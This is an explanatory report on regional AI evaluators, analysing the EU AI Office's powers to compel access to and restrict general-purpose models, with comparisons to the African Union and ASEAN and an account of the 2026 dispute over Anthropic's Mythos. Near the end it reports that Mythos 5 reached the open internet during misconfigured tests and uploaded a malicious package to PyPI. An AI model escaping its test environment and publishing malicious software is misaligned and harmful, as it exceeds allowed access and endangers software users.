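# Regional AI evaluators with and without legal power: the EU, the African Union and ASEAN

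## What makes a regional body's rules binding?

A regional AI evaluator is a body that tests AI models on behalf of several states in one region. The European Union has one in the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have AI strategies and guides, but no comparable authority over companies. Much of the difference depends on whether each body could adopt a binding rule that requires developers to let the regional evaluator test their models.

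A lot of law, most of it unrelated to AI, has to be in place before that rule can bind a company, especially one headquartered on another continent.

### What the rule would require

An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model. Evaluators give the model tasks, record what it does and use the record to answer a question, such as whether the model can help a novice break into a hospital's network or whether a determined user can get past its refusals.

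What evaluators can learn about a model depends heavily on the access they have. An application programming interface, or API, lets them send the model text and read its replies. With the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, they can run it on their own machines and alter it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for the EU's evaluations, lists both kinds of access, along with source code, the hosting infrastructure and whatever access the developer's own employees have. If nobody else has the authority to decide which access a test requires, the developer will decide.

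A regional body can hold two separate legal powers over AI models. The power to compel access is legal authority to order a provider (the EU AI Act's term for the company that develops a model and places it on the market) to open a model for testing, with a penalty for refusal. The power to block is legal authority to restrict, withdraw or prevent the supply of a model in a territory. The EU holds both under the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access, and its *Article 93* covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The access power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 92*.

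An authority that could compel access to a model but not block it might establish that the model is dangerous but be unable to keep it off the market. If it could block models but not compel access, it might ban one it had never examined, and would have to defend the ban in court with whatever evidence the developer had chosen to share. A body with neither power depends on voluntary access, which a provider grants by agreement and can end.

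### From a regional decision to a company

To make the access rule binding, an ordinary regional organisation first needs competence, meaning authority under its founding treaty to make rules on the subject. Without competence, its leaders can still issue a declaration or a guide, but that is soft law, which states an expectation and creates no legal obligation.

The members must then adopt the rule. If they decide by consensus, as ASEAN does, a single objection blocks it, and the wording tends to be limited to what the most reluctant government will accept. Majority voting can bind a government that voted against the rule.

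If the rule is a treaty, each state must also ratify it after adoption, which means formally agreeing to be bound. Ratification can be slow, even among close neighbours and on routine subjects. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands concluded a protocol on customs tariffs in Brussels on 25 July 1958. The Dutch law ratifying it dates from 16 December 1959, almost seventeen months later, which is a long time in the life of an AI model. Both dates come from *Judgment of 5. 2. 1963* (1963), a ruling of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

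Ratifying a treaty binds the state, but it does not necessarily make the treaty part of the law that the state's courts apply to companies. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes domestic law automatically, while in others the legislature must pass a law to give it effect, a step called domestication. Italy had such a law, Law No 1203 of 14 October 1957, for the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's forerunner. The Court of Justice (1964) cited that law when deciding what the treaty meant for an Italian electricity customer.

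A binding rule also needs an agency to apply it, with staff who can write to the developer, set a deadline and impose a fine. And it needs a court to enforce the agency's orders if the developer refuses to comply, and to hear the developer's complaint if it believes the agency has overreached.

If any link in this chain is missing, the company is not bound. For example, if a member state ratifies the treaty but never makes it part of domestic law, a developer there may owe the evaluator nothing. The state is in breach, because international law requires states to perform their treaties in good faith whatever their domestic law provides. But *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that only an injured state has standing to complain. That state must then rely on diplomacy or on a dispute procedure that the states have accepted. Few governments seem likely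 to do so over a neighbour's failure to make one company open one model to the evaluator.

### The scale between intergovernmental and supranational

An ordinary regional organisation is intergovernmental, meaning that each member is bound only by what it accepts. Under supranational law, by contrast, common institutions make rules that bind states, and often people and companies, without each state's consent to each rule. *European Integration and Supranational Governance* (Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, 1998) described the EU as such a polity, with rules that bind its member countries and their citizens.

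Most organisations fall somewhere between the two, and an organisation's position can vary by subject. In an earlier paper with the same title, Stone Sweet and Sandholtz (1997) set out to explain the shift from national to intergovernmental to supranational governance one policy sector at a time. Intergovernmental organisations can also make binding decisions, as the African Union shows, since some of its decision types bind its member states.

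The three dimensions that Abbott and colleagues proposed make it easier to see where a given rule falls. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds rather than recommends or encourages. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far states have given third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and perhaps to make further rules. Each can vary independently of the others. The table below lists five of the combinations that Abbott and colleagues describe, with their examples, and adds what the access rule would look like in the same form.

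| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example | The access rule in this form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Much of European Community law | Developers must open a model by named technical means and a fixed date; an agency and courts apply the rule |
| High | Low | High | The EEC's original competition rules | Developers must give "appropriate" access; an agency and courts decide what that means |
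| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | States promise to secure a defined form of access; no common body applies the promise |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | States promise to promote testing as their circumstances allow |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act (1975) | A guide lists in detail the access that developers should give; none of them has to |

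A long and technical guide, as in the bottom row, can look a lot like regulation without being binding. Abbott and colleagues observe that many non-binding instruments are remarkably precise and dense, presumably because their proponents think detail adds political weight.

The effect of a vague rule depends on who interprets it. Under a treaty with no common agency or court, the states and companies bound by the rule mostly interpret it for themselves, and can be expected to do so in their own favour. If an agency has the authority to interpret the rule, vagueness gives that agency more power. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the related point that high precision counts towards legalization but may indicate low delegation. In the EU, for example, the Commission's implementing regulation requires access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and leaves the Commission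 to specify the means in each case. This is less precise than a fixed list, but probably better for an evaluator whose methods will be out of date in a year.

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) divides an organisation's authority into two independent parts. Delegation is what states grant to international agents. Pooling is what they grant to collective bodies, where the issue is whether each state keeps its veto. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores seventy-six organisations on both, year by year from as early as 1950 up to 2010. A regional organisation could hire excellent evaluators and give them a laboratory, and still be unable to adopt the access rule over one member's objection.

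The legalization scale does not measure whether a rule binds companies directly or only governments. Abbott and colleagues put the agreements of the World Trade Organization in the same top category as European Community law, which is reasonable on their three dimensions, since the agreements are obligatory, precise and backed by a tribunal. But WTO agreements bind governments, and a company that ignores one has broken no law unless its own state has turned the agreement into national law.

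### How EU law reaches a company

EU law goes further, partly because of the treaties' text and partly because of two court rulings from the 1960s.

Under the principle of conferral in *Article 5* of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the competences that its member states have given it in the treaties. All other competences stay with the states. Article 4, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so an EU evaluator of military AI would have a weak legal basis.

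The EU treaties do not mention artificial intelligence. Marušić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that the Union legislated on it using Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows it to harmonise national laws that affect the internal market. Some member states had already begun to explore their own AI rules, so legislators could argue that differing national rules would obstruct trade. The Court of Justice accepts this argument even for obstacles that do not yet exist, if they are likely and the law aims to prevent them. It rejects the argument when market harmonisation is only incidental to the law's real purpose. In 2000 it annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because the directive was not sufficiently linked to the market.

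Critics have asked whether the AI Act exceeds that limit, since it also covers privacy, non-discrimination and human dignity. Marušić sees arguments on both sides, and finds the legal basis strong insofar as the Act prevents national rules from diverging. That argument seems fairly strong for the access rule, because without it twenty-seven governments could each demand their own test of the same model.

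The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, illustrates how the next step, adoption, usually works. It cites Article 114 and a proposal from the Commission, and the two institutions adopted it together. National parliaments received the draft but did not have to ratify the result. In the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, a qualified majority is enough for laws of this kind, so a government can vote against one and still be bound by it.

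How an EU law takes effect in member states depends on whether it is a regulation or a directive, the two main kinds. Under Article 288 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), a regulation is binding in its entirety and "directly applicable in all Member States", while a directive binds each state as to the result but leaves the form and methods to national authorities. Direct applicability means that the rule is law in each member state without a national act to domesticate it. The AI Act is a regulation, so its requirements need no transposition into national legislation, as EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, confirms.

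If the Union had put the access rule in a directive, each state would have had to write its own version, and some would have done so late. Until a state acted, the rule would not have bound private parties there, because the Court held in *Marshall* (1986) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party.

A regulation addresses categories of company rather than named ones, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation*, an entry in the EU's official legal glossary. To reach a particular developer, the Commission needs a decision, which under Article 288 binds those it names. Under the implementing regulation, when the Commission wants access to a model, it adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, whether they are established in the Union or in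 a third country, according to the wording reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

This structure depends on two doctrines that the articles above do not state. One is direct effect, which the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2023) defines as individuals' ability to claim rights under EU law and enforce them in national courts. The Court established it in February 1963 in *Van Gend en Loos*. A Dutch transport company had imported the chemical ureaformaldehyde from West Germany in September 1960. Dutch customs charged a duty of 8%, but the company maintained that the rate had been 3% when the EEC treaty took effect. Article 12 of the treaty barred member states from raising duties on trade with one another, and the Dutch tribunal hearing the company's appeal asked the Court whether a private company could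 rely on that article.

Three governments argued that it could not. Germany gave the plainest account of how ordinary treaties work. It argued that Article 12 placed an international obligation on states, that national legislatures had to implement it, and that a German customs duty that contravened it would still be valid in German law. The Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, also thought that the article bound only states. The Court of Justice disagreed. It described the Community as "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects include the nationals of the member states, and held that courts can apply a clear and unconditional prohibition without waiting for national legislation. It left the Dutch tribunal to decide which customs duty had actually applied in 1958.

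*Van Gend en Loos* concerned a company's right against a state, whereas the access rule puts a duty on a company. But in the same passage the Court said that Community law also imposes obligations on individuals independently of national legislation, which is the principle an evaluator needs.

Under the principle of primacy, EU law prevails over conflicting national law. Italy nationalised its electricity industry in 1962, and Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer with shares in one of the affected companies, refused to pay a bill from the new state utility, ENEL. Costa argued that the nationalisation law infringed the EEC treaty, and a small-claims judge in Milan asked the Court of Justice to interpret the provisions he cited.

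The Italian government called the request "absolutely inadmissible" because an Italian judge had to apply Italian law. As Mańko (2024) recounts in *Costa v Enel judgment*, the Italian Constitutional Court had already sided with the later national law a few months before, in a case over Costa's first unpaid bill. The Court of Justice ruled the other way. It held that the states had permanently limited their sovereign rights by creating the Community, and that their obligations would be merely contingent if any state could undo one by passing a later law. It also cited the forerunner of Article 288, reasoning that direct applicability would be meaningless if a state could cancel a regulation's effects at home. Costa himself gained less from the ruling, since two of the four treaty articles he relied on gave him no rights, and the Milan judge still had to apply the others. Because the principle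 still holds, a member state today could not shield a local AI company from testing by legislating an exemption.

None of this worked at once, because national courts had to send questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg and follow its answers. The history *Revolutionizing European law* calls the resulting system highly fragile. It dates the full effects of *Van Gend en Loos* to the years after the Single European Act of 1986, more than two decades after the judgment, although the treaty text had existed since 1957.

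### When an evaluator functions

Whether an evaluator has legal power is a separate question from whether it does useful work. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that they could ask whether legalization improves compliance. Similarly, if "functioning" meant having the power to compel access and the power to block, a body without those powers would fail by definition. In this report, a regional evaluator functions if it passes three tests, which concern access, findings and action.

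An evaluator needs to get enough access in time. How much is enough depends on the question. An API is enough to check whether a model answers dangerous requests, but testing whether a little extra training removes the safeguards requires the weights, or at least a way to retrain the model. The Commission's implementing regulation offers a workable standard, which is that no technical or other constraints should "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". "In time" means before the decision that the findings should inform, usually the decision to release the model.

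To meet the *findings* condition, an evaluator must be able to report sound findings. Sound findings require competent staff, tests that measure what they are supposed to measure, and independence from the developer. The results must also reach the people who need them, even when the developer dislikes them. An evaluator whose contract lets the developer suppress a bad result does not meet this condition, however good its science is.

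*Action* means that someone with authority acts on the findings. In the EU that can be the Commission, which may request mitigation measures where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the Union). Elsewhere it might be a national regulator, a ministry that decides which models the government buys, or the developer's own management. Letting a release go ahead also counts as action, provided a worse result would have changed the decision.

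An evaluator can pass all three on one model and fail on the next. This is a particular problem when access is voluntary, because developers that expect a bad result are the most likely to withdraw it. A record of successful tests with willing companies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the strongest evidence comes from cases where a developer had a reason to refuse.

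## What can the EU force an AI developer to do?

The EU's powers to compel access and to block come from Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, which cover supervision, and Article 101, which covers fines. The 2026 omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed much of the surrounding law but not the wording of these articles. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are products and services that use AI in sensitive settings such as recruitment, and put more AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision.

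The Commission uses these powers to enforce duties that depend on the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. If the model carries systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which trigger these extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to a guide to the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

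### Why the powers sit with the Commission

Member states and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls hybrid. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over providers of general-purpose models, so a French regulator cannot open its own case against Mistral, the Paris-based developer. It can ask the Commission to act. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get information about the model it is built on, the AI Office must supply any information that the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

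The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office therefore has no separate legal existence, and a company that wants to challenge it in court has to sue the Commission.

DATUREX's *Recital 162*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, justifies centralising the powers as a way to make the best use of expertise at Union level. This explains why the EU holds them instead of its twenty-seven member states, but not why they belong to a political institution rather than a specialised agency, as with medicines and aviation safety.

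The Meroni doctrine, an old constraint in EU law, explains much of this. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two bodies that the treaty had not created run a scrap-metal levy. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled the decision imposing it in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion. Whoever exercises such discretion is making policy, and the treaty had given that job to particular institutions.

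The doctrine has loosened. In 2014 the Court upheld the power of an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to ban short selling in an emergency, because legislation set precise conditions for a ban. ESMA also fines credit rating agencies, using a list of infringements and amounts that legislators wrote. An EU agency could therefore probably test AI models, and might even fine a company for refusing access if the law set the size of the fine.

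The Commission's powers, as the AI Act words them, would be much harder to delegate. The Commission may request measures "where necessary and appropriate", up to taking a model off the market, and may set any fine below a ceiling that can reach billions of euros. This discretion is close to the kind that the Court refused to let the High Authority delegate.

Keeping the powers in the Commission makes the evaluator somewhat less independent. The European Commission describes the AI Office as both enforcing the rules and promoting an "innovative ecosystem" of trustworthy AI. An official who wants to recall a popular model has to persuade an institution that is also trying to attract AI investment and negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the largest developers are headquartered.

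### How a case begins

Most cases will probably start with talks between the AI Office and the developer. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, so the AI Office had spent a year on these dialogues by the time its powers took effect.

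Companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the duties, can expect more trust. The Commission has told non-signatories, the most prominent of which is Meta, to expect more requests for information (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The AI Office can act on its own monitoring or on outside information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build systems on someone else's model and think the model's provider has broken the rules. These companies have some of the provider's documentation and use the model daily, so they may notice problems that an outsider would miss. They also depend on the provider commercially, which gives them a reason not to complain. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act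 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with providers.

The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent AI experts, can send the AI Office a formal warning called a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute, it needs the support of a majority of the panel, or at least 31 experts. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and is free not to. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, so it is hard to know how readily 31 experts will agree about a model that most of them have had no special access to.

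The first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The European Commission can ask for the documentation that the provider has to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine for an incomplete answer, such as one that omits an unfavourable test result, is the same as for not answering.

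### Getting into the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at Union level. In either case, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

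These conditions seriously restrict the Commission only with smaller models. It cannot test a model without systemic risk just to find out what the model can do. It can evaluate the most capable models for systemic risk without first requesting information or suspecting a breach. Nor does it need an expert alert, because Article 92 mentions alerts only as a notable example of what can prompt an evaluation.

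The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusal. The Act itself mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" as means of access. The implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves, is far more demanding. It lets the European Commission ask for access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and ask to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. This seems to cover reading or altering a model's internal activations while it is answering.

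If a provider's employees use a version of the released model that has no refusal training, the Commission can presumably request the same access, even if customers don't have it. Providers may object that the Act exempts research and development before release.

The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements for performance, latency and throughput. Without them, a provider could technically comply and still make the evaluation useless. For example, if a test needs 10,000 runs and the provider's account allows only 100 a day, the test would take 100 days, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

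The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that can read the evaluators' prompts learns which dangers they are looking for. It could patch those weaknesses and leave similar ones in place, or train the next model on the questions. It would also know roughly how the test had gone before the Commission said anything. A developer can refuse the same request from evaluators who need its permission to work.

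The Commission may run the tests itself or appoint outside experts, either directly from the scientific panel or through a call for expressions of interest or a procurement procedure. It may also keep a standing list of experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably sensible, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and many of those have worked for the developers, but it leaves a lot to the Commission's judgement.

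Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This high bar should make it difficult for providers to delay a test by objecting to the expert.

The Commission also takes on obligations when it handles a leading developer's weights. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with effective cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts must also commit to security protocols and confidentiality. A provider resisting a demand for weights will probably argue that a test on its own servers would provide the same information with less risk of theft, and for many tests that will be a good argument.

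Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets a standard number of days for granting access, and the Commission may extend a deadline if the provider gives substantiated reasons.

### Taking a model off the market

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 allows it to request that the provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. If an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask the provider to mitigate it. It may also ask the provider to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply with these requests can be fined.

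The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. For models, withdrawal would mean stopping further supply, and recall would mean getting the model back or disabling its use. A provider that serves a model from its own computers can do both. If it has published the weights, it can take down its own copy, but nobody can recall the copies others have downloaded.

The article's clause on ordinary compliance names Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider has skipped its risk assessment, the Commission can fine it but cannot use that clause to order the assessment. The Commission would itself have to evaluate the model and then request mitigation.

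However, the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not mention an infringement or a completed evaluation. Read literally, it covers a dangerous model even if its provider has followed every rule, as long as the measure is "necessary and appropriate".

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. Such commitments could make models safer much faster than litigation would, but they could also be vague. The outcome will depend largely on whether the Commission has tested the model before it accepts them.

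The Commission's fastest route to a ban is to order interim measures under the implementing regulation. It may do so before it opens proceedings for a fine, and the measures can include preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission can act without a finished evaluation, but the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It must also make a prima facie finding that the Act has been infringed, meaning a finding that holds up on a first look at the evidence.

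This power may not survive a court challenge. The implementing regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its basis, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. Neither mentions interim bans. A provider could argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a substantive power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that an interim measure only imposes the restriction earlier. That reply has some force, but a developer with a new flagship model to sell would have a strong reason to challenge it in court.

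### The size of the fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently do any of four things: infringe the relevant provisions of the Act, fail to answer an information request properly, fail to comply with a measure under Article 93, or fail to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

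Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing access or information. Article 101(1)(d) puts refusal of access under the same 3% ceiling as the other breaches, and the lower figures do not appear in Article 101. They probably come from Article 99(5), which applies them to misleading information about AI systems. The difference matters to an evaluator because a lower fine for refusing access would make refusal the cheapest way for a developer to hide a serious breach.

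The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The percentage is larger for developers with turnover above €500 million.

Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, so the percentage sets Alphabet's maximum fine. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, 3% would be only €600,000, so the fixed sum applies and the maximum is €15 million, or 75% of a year's turnover. Article 99 caps small companies' fines for AI systems at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule, so the start-up has to rely on the requirement that a fine be proportionate. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take account of any commitments the provider has made.

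A €9 billion fine would be large even for Alphabet, but a company that expects to earn more from a model than it would lose in fines might decide to pay. For AI systems, the omnibus allows the AI Office to impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that an operator refuses to submit to an investigation or inspection. For models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but its first paragraph lets the Commission impose only fines. If a developer kept refusing access to a model, the Commission would presumably have to adopt a new access decision and fine the next refusal.

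The omnibus also lets the AI Office inspect companies when it supervises AI systems. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. The articles on models contain no similar power, although the AI Office can still inspect developers that build systems on their own models, such as chatbots, because it supervises most of those systems. But an inspection has to concern the system's compliance, and much of what evaluators would want to see is kept outside the EU.

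### The developer's defences

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. An authority must state the exact reasons for a measure. It must also normally hear the company first and give it at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act before the hearing, which could mean an interim ban on a model, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

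Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the provider can normally see the full versions but may not show them to the provider. Internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel remain confidential, which could become contentious if a case depends on how the Commission's staff interpreted a test.

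The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for model access, restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years. The period also pauses while a challenge to the Commission's decision is before the EU courts, so a provider cannot avoid a fine by prolonging litigation.

A company that challenges a Commission decision goes first to the General Court and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They can review an access decision or a recall only for legality, and annul it if it is unlawful. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it at the company's request. In an access dispute, that request may matter more than the final judgment, because there is little left to protect once the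 evaluators have seen the weights.

### Where the powers stop

The Act does not require a provider to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The closest requirement is that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so this notice could arrive months before release, but the provider does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

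The omnibus created a form of advance approval for certain high-risk AI systems, but not for models. It made the AI Office responsible for assessing these systems before they go on the market, while notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate, carry out the testing. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The EU's legal powers to get access to a model before release are weaker than they appear. The Commission can learn a great deal at that stage through dialogue if the provider cooperates, but its power to require access is clearest once the model is on the market and in use.

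The powers also depend on a link to the EU market, which a developer creates by placing a model on that market, either separately or as part of one of its own products. The Future of Life Institute argues that the Act could also cover a developer that sells a model only outside the EU, if another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU. It acknowledges that this reading still needs to be confirmed in practice.

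The Commission has no power over a developer that keeps its model out of the EU entirely, however dangerous the model is. A developer that leaves after a dispute would still owe a fine for what it did before, but the Commission would have to collect it through national courts, most easily from assets in the EU. In practice, the Commission's leverage over a foreign developer comes largely from the value of selling to Europe. This gives it a lot of leverage over most companies, but a regulator with a smaller regional market would have less, even with an identical law.

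Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. AI is developing so quickly that most of those models will be obsolete by then.

Staffing is the limit most likely to matter day to day. The AI Office has more than 125 people, but that total includes administrative assistants and people working on everything from supporting national authorities to promoting innovation. Christoph describes the unit responsible for systemic-risk models as small and says qualified outside evaluators are in even shorter supply. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

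The EU AI Office has had difficulty hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two members of the Office had moved that year to its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The institute had started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million.

In response, the Commission plans to add 40 positions in two of the Office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The omnibus also added a paragraph to Article 64 that entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but this does not override the budgetary procedure, so it guarantees no particular number of staff. The accompanying recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the 40 new posts are contract positions.

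## What did the EU's powers achieve in 2026?

By early December 2026 the Commission had used only the mildest of its new powers, the power to request information. It had sent dozens of requests and was still assessing some of the replies. The year's best-known dispute over access to a model concerned Mythos, made by the American developer Anthropic, and most of it happened before the powers took effect on 2 August.

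### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and said that it could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. Such a model can help both defend and attack networks, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme later grew to about 200 organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

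The Commission talked to Anthropic for weeks without getting access to Mythos, in what the news site The Decoder counted as "four to five meetings". Anthropic's rival OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access on its own initiative. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that the exchanges with Anthropic were good but had not reached a stage where the Commission could speculate about access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, Regnier avoided the question. It is therefore unclear at how many of the meetings the Commission requested access and Anthropic refused. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials still planned to request access on a visit to San Francisco.

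The European Parliament also pressed for access. In May, 30 of its members from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the tools. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports both events.

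Around 1 June, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would give ENISA access. The Commission confirmed only that it had held several productive meetings about possible future access, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on what ENISA would get and how it could use it, which took months.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newly launched models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends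 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the US use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

The government partly reversed the order in late June, when it allowed Anthropic to redeploy Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export them. The block lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that officials had used the time to work with Anthropic on Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 then returned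 worldwide, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, according to Techzine.

On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and more than three months after the offer to ENISA. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. On 9 September, Anthropic had published an assessment of incidents in which its models reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

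By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not have access to it. According to an insider cited by Techzine, the UK's AI Security Institute did not have access either, though it had been one of the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos.

### Did the approaching powers change Anthropic's conduct?

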